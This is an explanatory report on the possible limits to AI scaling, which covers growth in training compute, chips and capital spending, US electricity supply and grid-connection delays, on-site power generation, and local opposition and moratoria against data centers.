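# What could halt AI scaling: past causes of technology stalls applied to compute, data, energy and investment

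## The AI trends at issue and what counts as a stall

AI scaling means improving AI models by using more computing power, training data, electricity and money. Much of the recent progress in chatbots, coding tools and similar systems has come from scaling, which has been unusually fast. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that the computing power used for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. By comparison, mobile phone adoption doubled each year at its fastest, from 1980 to 1987, and human genome sequencing grew 3.3-fold a year between 2008 and 2015.

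Other technologies have advanced quickly for decades and then stalled. Airliners got faster from 1930 to about 1960, then levelled off at around 500 knots. Researchers discovered many antibiotics from the 1940s to the 1960s, but discoveries slowed once they had found the easy ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, uses both as analogues for what AI progress might do by 2030. It also includes Moore's law, under which computing power on chips doubled about every two years for five decades, and DNA sequencing, where progress sped up.

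A stall is a lasting fall in a trend's growth rate. It may be a slowdown (as with antibiotics), a plateau (as with airliners) or a reversal, in which the quantity shrinks. A quantity that used to grow fivefold a year and now only doubles has stalled, even though doubling every year is still fast.

Whether growth has stalled also depends on the baseline. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. That counts as a stall when measured against 2023, but 2023 is a poor baseline because the rush that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4 made it an exceptional year. Epoch AI also sees hints of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

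The binding constraint is the input whose shortage sets the overall growth rate at a given time. A company with chips for ten data centers and power for six can run only six, and buying more chips will not help. How long a shortage lasts depends on lead time, the time between deciding to build something and having it fully operating. The largest data centers now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A chip factory typically takes three to five years, as Bengio and colleagues note.

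Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on things that last for years, such as chips and buildings. Suppose a company's operations bring in $12 billion of cash in a year and it spends $10 billion on servers. Its free cash flow, the cash left after capex, is $2 billion. Its profit is higher because accountants spread the cost of the servers over their useful life, which is called depreciation. If the servers have a useful life of five years, only $2 billion of their cost counts against this year's profit. A company can therefore report healthy profits while its cash runs out.

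### Where the trends stand in late 2026

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For frontier language models, the most capable of their day, it grows fivefold a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026. The largest known training run that Epoch AI lists is for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5e26 FLOP (a 5 followed by 26 zeros). On trend, a run sixteen months later would be more than eight times as large, but it is unclear from public information whether anyone has done one. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that data on closed models have been thin since early 2025. Growth in training compute could therefore slow for a while before outsiders noticed.

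Chips are easier to count, because their makers publish sales. Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents, a unit named after the Nvidia chip that was state of the art in 2024. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, but perhaps only 12 to 16 million were running, since installation takes one or two quarters. That stock tripled during 2025. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total in late 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

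In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the single-site record for IT power, the electrical capacity that a site's computing hardware needs, had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. In June, it had found that the single-site record for computing power doubled every seven months. Computing power grows faster because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, as the current holder of the power record. Its capacity is 1,037 megawatts, more than San Diego draws on average.

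Known construction plans put the record for power at a single site at 2,263 megawatts in May 2028. That would lengthen the doubling time to about 17 months, but it probably wouldn't be a stall, because the plans may leave out some sites that could hold the record by then. Epoch AI counts a planned site only once construction has started, and a site can be built in under two years. The plans for computing power that Epoch AI listed in June imply a doubling about every eight months until January 2028.

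Hyperscaler capex has been growing about 70% a year, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026), from the research firm BloombergNEF, covers a wider group, the 14 largest listed data-center operators. It expects their spending to rise from a little under $450 billion in 2025 to close to $750 billion in 2026, nearly the same growth rate.

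The last trend is power for AI as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, close to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch multiplied each chip's rated power by the number sold, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other overheads. This is a capacity figure that assumes every chip is installed and running at full power, so actual consumption is lower.

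The table sets the growth rates side by side, with the missing ones worked out from the others.

| Trend | Latest level | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, largest models | 5e26 FLOP (July 2025) | 5x | 5 months |
| Computing power, largest site | 760,000 H100-equivalents (May 2026) | 3.3x | 7 months |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold | 20 million H100-equivalents (end of 2025) | 2.6x to 3x | 8 to 9 months |
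| IT power, largest site | 1,037 megawatts (November 2026) | 2.3x | 10 months |
| Hyperscaler capex | $750 billion (2026, 14 operators) | 1.7x | 16 months |

### What would remain if spending went flat

Training compute outruns everything else in the table, including the money. Writing it as a product shows how:

training compute = spending × operations per dollar × utilization × duration

Spending is the purchase value of the chips a run occupies. Using rental bills would count duration twice, because they already depend on how long the run lasts. Operations per dollar is the peak speed, in operations per second, that a dollar of chips buys. Utilization is the share of that peak speed the run achieves. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a good check, using figures from Epoch AI's 2024 study. Meta used 16,000 H100s for 72 days, and each H100 can do about 1e15 operations per second in the number format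 Meta used. At full speed, the chips would have done about 1e26 operations. The run took about 4e25, so utilization was around 40%.

The growth rates of the four factors multiply in the same way. Epoch AI finds that training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together these give a factor of 1.4 × 1.3, or about 1.8. To reach fivefold annual growth, spending and utilization must supply the remaining factor of 2.7. Nearly all of that must come from spending, because raising utilization from 40% to 100% would yield a factor of 2.5 only once.

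If spending on the largest runs froze, training compute would still grow about 1.8-fold a year, doubling every 14 months instead of every five. Part of that growth would come from longer runs, but Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, in part because a developer who waits can start with better algorithms. On the current trend, runs will reach that length around 2027 (90% range 2025 to 2029). After that, compute would grow only through better chips, at 1.3-fold a year, and would take more than two and a half years to double.

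Flat capex is a milder case, because each year's new chips add to the existing stock. If world spending on AI chips had stayed at its 2025 level, the total stock would still have grown about 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third, with annual growth then slowing towards 1.3-fold (assuming nobody retires old chips). That is a stall by the definition above, but far from a plateau.

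### Projections to 2030

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI examined whether fourfold annual growth could physically continue until 2030. It estimated what would be available by then for each of four possible limits, using utilities' forecasts, chip makers' expansion plans and its own research. For power and chips, it assumed that one developer could obtain 10% to 40% of the supply. From these estimates, it calculated the largest possible training run, lasting two to nine months.

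| Limit | Available by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, single campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power, linked sites across the US | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Tokens are the word fragments, or their image and audio counterparts, that models train on. Latency, the least familiar of the limits, arises because each training step can start only after the previous one finishes, and signals take time to cross the hardware. Developers can reduce the number of steps by processing more data in each, but this stops helping beyond a certain batch size.

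Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP, 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would likely be possible by 2030. It expected power to be the first limit and chips the second. A 2e29 run would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts. Epoch expected chips to be four times as efficient by 2030, a more compact number format to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long, which together would cut the power needed 24-fold. The run would therefore need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts. The judgement that 2e29 is feasible is a central one, and the ranges are wide enough that the low ends for power, chips and data all fall short of it.

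Some of the study's inputs have already proved too cautious. Its central estimate was that about 30 gigawatts would be available for AI data centers in the US by 2030, up from 3 in North America at the end of 2023. The AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would have needed about that much power. This overstates the build-out because it compares worldwide chip sales with US power and counts chips not yet installed, but the two dates are four to five years apart.

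Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, shifted the emphasis from physical limits to willingness to pay; the 2024 study had left investment decisions almost entirely aside. It projects models trained with 1,000 times the compute of 2025 models, on clusters costing around $200 billion. According to the paper, the most likely causes of a departure from trend are a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, and a shift in how AI research is done, though such a shift could also speed things up. *AI in 2030* extends recent growth unless there is an obvious reason not to. That is a reasonable baseline, but it will miss any stall whose cause is not yet obvious.

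In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues repeated the main finding that growth to 2030 is technically feasible, but raised doubts about funding. The largest runs already cost about $500 million in computing alone, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If revenue disappoints, companies may cut back sharply. Their chapter gives two figures for growth by 2030, 125-fold and roughly 3,000-fold. Both fit fivefold annual growth, the first over three years (5³ = 125) and the second over five (5⁵ = 3,125), so they probably start from different dates.

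A newer argument is that the leading AI companies' growth will slow once they use most of the world's AI chips. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, which is how they could grow faster than the total supply. If they started at 20% and their share grew by a third each year, they would reach about 80% within five years. From then on they could grow only as fast as the world's stock of chips, and keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling capex every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks that is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. The concern is about the end of the decade. In August 2026 Epoch AI judged from Anthropic's build-out that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, even though the five hyperscalers' capex was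 by then on course to exceed their operating cash flow.

### How to score a warning sign

A warning sign is a measurable quantity that supposedly changes before a trend stalls. Its usefulness depends on how often it appeared before real stalls (hits), which people tend to remember, and how often it appeared when no stall followed (false alarms).

An example with invented numbers shows why that misleads. Suppose 10% of trends stall within a given period, and a sign appears before 80% of stalls but also in 40% of trends that don't stall. Out of 100 trends, eight of the ten that stall show the sign, as do 36 of the 90 that don't. Only eight of the 44 trends with the sign therefore stall. Seeing the sign raises the chance of a stall from 10% to about 18%, so the trend will probably still continue.

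A sign that caught every stall would raise the share of flagged trends that stall only to 22%. Cutting false alarms from 40% to 10%, with hits left at 80%, would raise it to 47%. When events are rare, reducing false alarms improves a sign's reliability more than catching more of the events does. The sign's absence is also informative, since only two of the 56 trends without it stall, which is under 4%.

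Whether a warning comes early enough depends on how long it takes to respond. Six months' warning is plenty for an investor who can sell shares, but nearly useless to a company halfway through building a chip factory that takes four years.

An analyst might not have been able to see the sign at the time, because figures get revised and some arrive late or never. Part of Epoch AI's chip count for the last quarter of 2025 was an extrapolation, and the training compute of closed models may stay secret for good. Hindsight also biases the choice of sign, since anyone who already knows which trends stalled can find some quantity that began to fall beforehand. Histories of technology focus on the trends that did stall and mostly omit the scares that came to nothing, so a count based on them will make almost any sign look more reliable than it was.

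## Electricity supply and the time it takes to connect to the grid

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI expected power to be the first physical limit on AI scaling. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, went further and called electricity the most acutely binding constraint on American computing capacity. Most of the evidence concerns the US, which hosts a large share of the world's AI chips.

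The US has enough electricity over the year. Utilities size the grid for the few hours when demand is highest, so many plants run below capacity the rest of the time. According to the magazine Works in Progress, the shortage is in grid connections, because new data centers and the power plants that would supply them cannot connect quickly.

### From application to running data center

A developer who wants grid power first applies to the local utility, which studies how the new load would change power flows and whether the network needs upgrades. These studies have become a bottleneck. Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel (2025) found in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Texas was receiving tens of gigawatts of requests a month but had approved just over one gigawatt in a year.

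If the study calls for upgrades, the utility must build them. New power lines are the slowest part, since permits for an interstate line typically take more than four years and sometimes eleven. The business site Quartz cites two counts of the high-voltage lines the US completed in 2024, 888 miles and 322 miles. Both are far below the nearly 4,000 miles the country built in 2013.

The site also needs transformers, which change the voltage, and switchgear, the breakers and switches that isolate faults. Prices of large power transformers have risen 77% since 2019, and the US imports about 80% of its supply. Switchgear is scarce too, because data centers and power plants compete for the same standard units.

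Finally, someone has to generate the power, and a new plant needs its own connection study and transformers. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, reports that US power projects completed in 2025 took a median of five years from connection request to operation. Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, also from SemiAnalysis, give the current waits for gas plants and their parts.

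| Step | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New power plant, from connection request to operation | 5 years (US median); over 8 years (average in PJM) | Osmonbekov; Quartz |
| New high-voltage line | 10 years or more | Quartz |
| Large power transformer | 128 weeks (mid-2025) | Quartz |
| Transformer for a power plant | 3 to 4 years, normally 18 months | Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Gas turbine | 3 to 4 years, normally 18 months | Ontiveros and colleagues |
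| Large gas plant, from planning to operation | 4 to 6 years | Ontiveros and colleagues |

Some of these waits overlap, so the total is less than their sum. But any one of them can take longer than building a large data center, which developers can finish in under two years. Ontiveros and colleagues describe a typical case in which a utility promises 500 megawatts for 2027, then moves the date to 2029 because the transformers and breakers won't arrive sooner. The utility often pays no penalty for the delay.

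### Which step binds where

PJM runs the grid for 13 states and the District of Columbia, including Northern Virginia's dense cluster of data centers. Its main constraint is now building generation rather than completing connection studies. Power projects totalling about 57 gigawatts have passed those studies, but many never get built. Since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24 gigawatts of projects that already had signed connection agreements, largely because of refused permits, late equipment and failed financing. PJM also holds auctions in which it pays plants to be available at peak times, and the auction for 2027–28 fell about 6.5 gigawatts short of the requirement.

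The constraint in Texas is permission to draw power through the existing lines. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, adopted rules in mid-2026 that give each large site a maximum it may take from the grid. A 1,000-megawatt data center might take 100 megawatts and generate the rest itself. Another option lets a site connect at full size if ERCOT can reduce its power draw when lines are overloaded. Both arrangements let a data center open before new lines are built.

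Electricity supply and connection times vary by utility. NERC, which monitors the reliability of the North American grid, sees a risk of supply shortfalls over the next decade in 13 of the 23 areas it assesses. Local opposition and moratoria can delay a data center even where there is spare power.

### Is the grid already full?

Ontiveros and colleagues calculate how much new load each part of the US grid could take. They subtract peak demand and the reserve that regulators require from the capacity that grid operators can count on. The remainder is close to zero across the country, and they expect it to turn negative by 2027.

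The result depends heavily on how much of the new capacity is counted as dependable. The US is adding more than 20 gigawatts each of solar and batteries a year, but solar panels all stop producing at sunset, and a four-hour battery can run at full power for only four hours. Each additional panel or battery therefore helps less than the last. Allowing for this, Ontiveros and colleagues expect the grid to gain only about 15 gigawatts of dependable capacity a year, rising to over 20 by 2030. They expect data center additions to grow from 21 gigawatts in 2026 to 84 a year by 2030.

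Ho, Edelman and colleagues at Epoch AI argue in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025) that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, as Epoch AI's *AI energy use* summarizes it. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives two reasons for this view. First, power costs little compared with chips, so anyone who can afford the chips can probably afford the power. Second, steady electricity prices suggest that US generation stayed flat for decades because demand did, so supply should grow once customers want more.

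The second reason is weaker than the first, because steady prices explain why the industry stopped building but are little evidence of how fast it can start again. Rob Gramlich, who runs the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that after 25 years of little growth the industry had "got out of practice".

The two sides also expect very different amounts of demand. Ostrovsky extrapolates to about 100 gigawatts for all US AI data centers by 2030, little more than Ontiveros and colleagues expect the country to add in 2030 alone. Reaching 100 gigawatts would require adding about 20 gigawatts a year from now on, which is roughly all the dependable capacity the grid is due to gain each year. Gramlich attributes half of demand growth to other uses, such as factories, electric cars and heating. So even on the lower forecast, AI could not keep growing on trend with ordinary grid connections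 alone. Whether that matters depends on the alternatives to those connections and what they cost.

### What a gigawatt costs

In 2025 Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would cost $200 billion and need nine gigawatts (PYMNTS, *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*). That is about $22 billion per gigawatt, taken here as the price of the chips and other computing hardware. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026) puts the price of a data center with its own power plant at $20 million or more per megawatt. The plant accounts for about $5 million of that, which leaves about $15 million per megawatt, or $15 billion per gigawatt, for the building.

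Drawing one gigawatt continuously for a year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. At 8.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, about the average US industrial price in 2025, that costs about $750 million.

| Item | Purchase price | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware, over 5 years | $22 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Building, cooling and wiring, over 15 years | $15 billion | $1.0 billion |
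| Electricity | | $0.75 billion |
| Total | | $6.15 billion |

Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total by 12%. The price would have to rise about sevenfold before electricity cost as much as everything else combined. These figures are rough and leave out interest on the $37 billion. Including it would make electricity's share smaller.

The same calculation works for a developer who builds a power plant on site. If the developer writes off the $5 billion plant in only five years, and running it costs as much as grid power would have, the total cost rises by about 16%. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI cloud business earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt, so opening six months earlier would bring in $5 billion to $6 billion, about the price of the plant. Holbrook and colleagues put this revenue as high as $100 billion and conclude that a plant can pay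 for itself in 20 days. That is a best case, because it assumes the whole gigawatt serves paying customers, while AI companies also use many of their chips for research and training.

The cost argument is convincing for a single developer, who can outbid a utility for a turbine, but less so for the industry as a whole, because developers together can't buy more turbines than the factories make. Higher prices will eventually lead to bigger factories, but until then they mostly determine who gets the turbines.

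### Ways around the grid

The main alternative is on-site generation, which the industry calls behind-the-meter power because it sits on the customer's side of the electricity meter. Pandey and colleagues compared the options in December 2025.

| Equipment | Cost per kilowatt | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Turbines adapted from jet engines | $1,700 to $2,000 | 18 to 36 months |
| Small industrial turbines | $1,500 to $1,800 | 12 to 36 months |
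| Piston engines running on gas | $1,700 to $2,000 | 15 to 24 months |
| Fuel cells | $3,000 to $4,000 | weeks to install, once delivered |

By September 2026 the turbine makers had sold out through 2030. A resale market for delivery slots has emerged, and one buyer paid 46% more in total to get an earlier slot. Many buyers have turned to piston engines, which utilities rarely want and more companies can make. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with large off-grid orders from data centers, up from 12 a year earlier. More than 500 engines will power OpenAI's 1.4-gigawatt campus in Shackelford County, Texas.

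Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts of firm orders for on-site power at AI data centers, including about 20 gigawatts from the second quarter of 2026. They expect only about three gigawatts of computing capacity to be running on such power by the end of 2026. The two numbers aren't quite comparable, because a site without a grid connection needs spare generators. The Shackelford campus has 2.3 gigawatts of engines for its 1.4 gigawatts of computing, and at that ratio 75 gigawatts of equipment would support about 46 gigawatts of computing. If the computing capacity running on on-site power doubled every year, it would reach 46 gigawatts around the end of 2030. Holbrook and colleagues expect growth at least that fast for several years, but outsiders can't easily check SemiAnalysis's forecasts because the firm sells the project data behind them.

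Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico shows how permits and pipeline approvals can delay a project's power supply. Under federal rules, a plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year faces a much longer review. Even a fairly clean gas plant reaches that limit at about 260 megawatts if it runs all year. In November 2025 the developer applied for two separate plants, each just under the limit. After more than 7,000 public comments, it withdrew both applications and switched to fuel cells, which emit far less. The state's supreme court then halted the new permit proceeding in August 2026. The gas pipeline was due that month but didn't yet have an approved route. Holbrook and colleagues don't expect full power before mid-2028.

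Ostrovsky's main example of speed, xAI's 140-megawatt data center in Memphis, went from start to operation in 122 days using gas turbines. xAI later put the turbines for its second Memphis site just across the state line in Mississippi, which let them run for up to a year without an air permit. Opponents are challenging that exemption in federal court. Some developers may not be able to move as fast.

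Batteries typically store two to four hours of power, so they can't replace a power plant, but they can cover short peaks and smooth sudden swings in demand. At xAI's first Memphis site, the load jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, which wears out turbine shafts, and the company installed 150 megawatts of batteries to absorb the swings.

The cheapest way to connect new data centers may be for them to use less power when the grid is most strained. Researchers at Duke University estimated that the existing US grid could take 76 gigawatts of new load if the new customers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, or about 22 hours at full power. At 0.5%, the estimate rises to 98 gigawatts, according to the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* gives a range of 76 to 126 gigawatts and argues that AI work is much easier to pause than ordinary cloud computing.

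In theory, this could cover most of Ostrovsky's 100 gigawatts without new power plants. But the estimate doesn't account for whether local lines can carry the power, and utilities need proof that a customer will cut back on the hottest day of the year. Ontiveros and colleagues agree that flexible data centers could free up tens of gigawatts, but expect contracts and regulation to slow adoption. An advisory board to the US Energy Department also found that flexible demand eases the strain but doesn't remove the need for firm power, according to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*. Texas's new rules are an early test of flexible demand.

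### How much one training run may need

*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, projects that the largest single training runs will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030. The largest US power plant has a capacity of about 7 gigawatts. Even if the capacity of the largest data center site grew only at the slower pace that known construction plans imply, it would reach about 8 gigawatts by the end of 2030, well within the projected range. A developer that can't get that much power at one site could also spread a run over several.

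### Two earlier power scares

The US has built power plants much faster than it does today. Between about 1998 and 2004, developers added roughly 200 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity after several states opened their electricity markets to competition. General Electric alone shipped more than 60 gigawatts of turbines in 2001. Ontiveros and colleagues expect the US to add less than 10 gigawatts of gas plants a year in 2026 and 2027.

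Then the dot-com bubble burst, the energy trader Enron went bankrupt, and the companies that had ordered turbines in bulk stopped buying. Production at General Electric and Siemens later recovered somewhat, but fell to under 10 gigawatts a year each between 2017 and 2022. Pandey and colleagues think this history helps explain the makers' caution now, which contributes to the present shortage. General Electric's successor, GE Vernova, plans to reach 24 gigawatts a year, far below its 2001 peak, without enlarging its factories. The four Western firms that cast most of the blades and vanes have even more to lose if AI demand disappears.

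A bad forecast had helped to feed the boom. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills claimed in *Forbes* that the internet already used 8% of US electricity and that the digital economy would use half of it within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the 8% figure was about eight times too high, largely because it assumed that computers and network equipment drew far more power than they did. Total US electricity use then grew by only 0.1% a year from 2005 to 2020, according to government figures in The Motley Fool's *Is energy the real AI bottleneck?*. Our World in Data estimates that data centers now use about 5% of US electricity. That excludes the home and office computers Huber and Mills also counted, but the total including them is still far below half.

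Today's forecasts rest on better evidence. Electricity use by AI data centers grew 50% worldwide in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency, and developers have paid for much of the equipment they expect to use. The 1999 error was in the starting point, which is easier to check now, but forecasters can still get the growth rate wrong.

### Queues, backlogs and forecasts as warning signs

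Queue length is the weakest of the three signs. Developers who want one data center often apply to several utilities and build wherever they get power first, so a single 500-megawatt project can appear as two gigawatts of demand. In mid-2024 the utility AEP Ohio had 35 gigawatts of requests, and 68% of them came from applicants who didn't control the land. Queues for new power plants also overstate what gets built. Of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2019, 13% was operating by the end of 2024 and 77% had been withdrawn.

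A shrinking queue is no more reliable. *'A bend in the trajectory'* (Munis, 2026) reports that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie found developers added 25 gigawatts to the US data-center pipeline in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the quarter before. So far the slowdown looks like a false alarm, because only a third of the pipeline was under active development and orders for on-site power surged a few months later.

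Waiting times are more informative because they come from projects that opened, but they reflect applications made years earlier. The five-year median for 2025 describes plants that applied around 2020. Waits also more than doubled between the mid-2000s and the early 2020s while AI kept growing, so treating longer waits as a sign of an AI stall would have been wrong for years.

Equipment backlogs are the most useful indicator. A gas plant that hasn't ordered its turbine by now is very unlikely to open before 2029, so the backlog gives two or three years' notice of how much capacity the grid can gain. It is a weaker guide to how much power AI can get, because buyers can switch to engines, fuel cells or flexible connections. It also includes speculative orders, since some buyers have reserved turbines without a site to put them on. Buyers also over-ordered before 2002. That long backlog did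 come before a stall, but the stall was in demand for turbines, and it left too many power plants rather than too few.

Load forecasts have missed in both directions. Huber and Mills's forecast was far too high, while EPRI's 2024 scenarios now look too low. Those scenarios had data centers using 4.6% to 9.1% of US electricity in 2030, according to Energy Central's *AI, Data Centers And Load Growth*, but EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) puts the share at 9% to 17%. NERC's forecast of ten-year growth in peak demand rose 69% in a single year. Forecasts give years of notice, but utilities base them partly on connection requests, which include duplicates.

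Commitments that cost money are harder to inflate, though they still need checking against each other. For example, the Nexus Hubbard campus has applied for an air permit covering 5,230 megawatts of generators, but its gas contract is enough to run only about 750 megawatts.

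## Local opposition and moratoria on data centers

A developer with chips and a power contract still needs permission to build, which in the US comes mostly from local officials. In 2026, these officials refused or postponed permission far more often than before. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year.

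### How opponents stop a project

Many large data centers need the local council to rezone the land. The council can refuse, or it can remove data centers from the list of permitted uses. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026), New Brunswick, New Jersey, removed them less than two weeks after a proposal became public, at a meeting that more than 300 people tried to attend in a room built for 80. Developers often give up before the vote. They withdrew four of the six blocked projects listed in Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which covers the two years to March 2025.

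Voters can undo a data center's approval by replacing the officials who gave it. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, they recalled two port officials in June 2023, and the new board cancelled a $100 million data center a month later. Opponents can also sue, and by March 2025 activist groups had filed at least three lawsuits against a $24.7 billion project in Prince William County, Virginia. Developers sue too, and TechRadar reports that Hill County, Texas, rescinded a one-year ban after one did.

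Data centers also face opposition over how they get their power. In Coweta County, Georgia, opposition to a data center grew sharply after the utility moved to force the sale of roughly 300 properties for its power line. Generating power on site avoids some of those lines, but Data Center Watch expects projects with their own power plants to attract extra opposition. A developer who avoids the wait for a grid connection may therefore face a longer fight over permits.

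Utility regulators can also make data centers pay more of their grid connection costs. Texas regulators have proposed a standard contract that would make large customers pay the full cost of their connection facilities. Such rules rarely stop an AI project by themselves, because power is a small part of its total cost.

Residents most often object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise, falling property values and the loss of open land. Contracts can protect other customers from higher bills, and better equipment can reduce noise and water use. But residents who want to keep the land open will only be satisfied if the data center is built elsewhere. In a Gallup poll, 71% of Americans opposed having a data center in their neighborhood.

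### Who counts the blocked projects

Fortune (2026) reports that Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, an AI security consultancy. It sells its detailed reports, so it gains from interest in the subject, but it publishes its definitions. It gathers cases from local media, government filings, petitions and social media. A project counts as blocked if officials refuse it or the developer withdraws it in response to opposition. It counts as delayed if its schedule has slipped but the developer is still seeking approval. Data Center Watch warns that other problems, such as a lack of power, often contribute to blocks and delays.

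| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | at least 48 | $152 billion to $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | at least 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

Both totals in the 2025 range come from Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE*. The data for the latest quarter come from Uko (2026), *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first quarter of 2026, but only to 843 in the second.

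Opposition may not have weakened in the second quarter despite the drop, because a county that bans data centers before anyone applies has no projects to block. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists several such cases, including an Arkansas county whose moratorium runs through 2031.

### State pauses and the November votes

In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused state permits for data centers drawing 50 megawatts or more. It was the first statewide moratorium of its kind, although Maine had come within one House vote of a ban earlier in the year.

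Texas matters more for AI because OpenAI's Abilene and Shackelford County campuses are there. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* describes two separate pauses in the state. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking grid connections. ERCOT, the grid operator, then stopped giving data centers of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on, and paused its first group study of large projects. On September 21, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers.

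The environmental agency resumed issuing permits on November 16, before ERCOT had finished the audit. The first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). As of November 28, there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause. ERCOT planned to complete the audit by December 10 and present it a week later (KEDT, 2026, *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage*). Abbott lost re-election in November. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January, campaigned on keeping approvals paused until legislators pass new laws (HPPR, 2026, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*).

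Some work continued during the pause. Epoch AI estimates that the last two of Abilene's eight buildings came online around November 1, though Oracle, which leases the buildings, hasn't confirmed it. ERCOT also kept sorting the projects requesting power. In September it conditionally put 204 of them, totalling 66.4 gigawatts, in its top tier, and excluded 373 others, totalling 302.2 gigawatts, from the first group study. If the audit mainly removes speculative requests, it could help the serious ones.

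By November 4, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers and chosen tighter control in 46 of them, according to a Ballotpedia count cited in Greenwood (2026), *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*. The exception was in North Dakota, according to Whalen (2026), *Voters across the country reject data centers*. The measures ranged from outright bans to nonbinding advisory votes. These results probably overstate national opposition, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized.

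More than 300 cities, towns and counties, under 1% of the roughly 39,000 in the US, now have a ban or moratorium on data centers. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that most local moratoria are pauses while officials write rules. Some have little immediate effect. Boise, Idaho, had no applications for very large data centers when it imposed its moratorium a week after the election.

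### Do blocked projects disappear or move?

Data Center Watch's first report contains some of the best evidence that developers move blocked projects elsewhere. It counted $18 billion of blocked projects, including a $14 billion project in Arizona by the developer Tract. Three months after withdrawing that project, Tract announced a similar one nearby. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal at a nearby site as a separate project, so the original $14 billion still counts as blocked. Another developer, DC Blox, returned to its site near Richmond, Virginia, with a building a third of the size. About four-fifths of the blocked value therefore came back in some form, but the count covers only six projects, and Tract's makes up most of the value.

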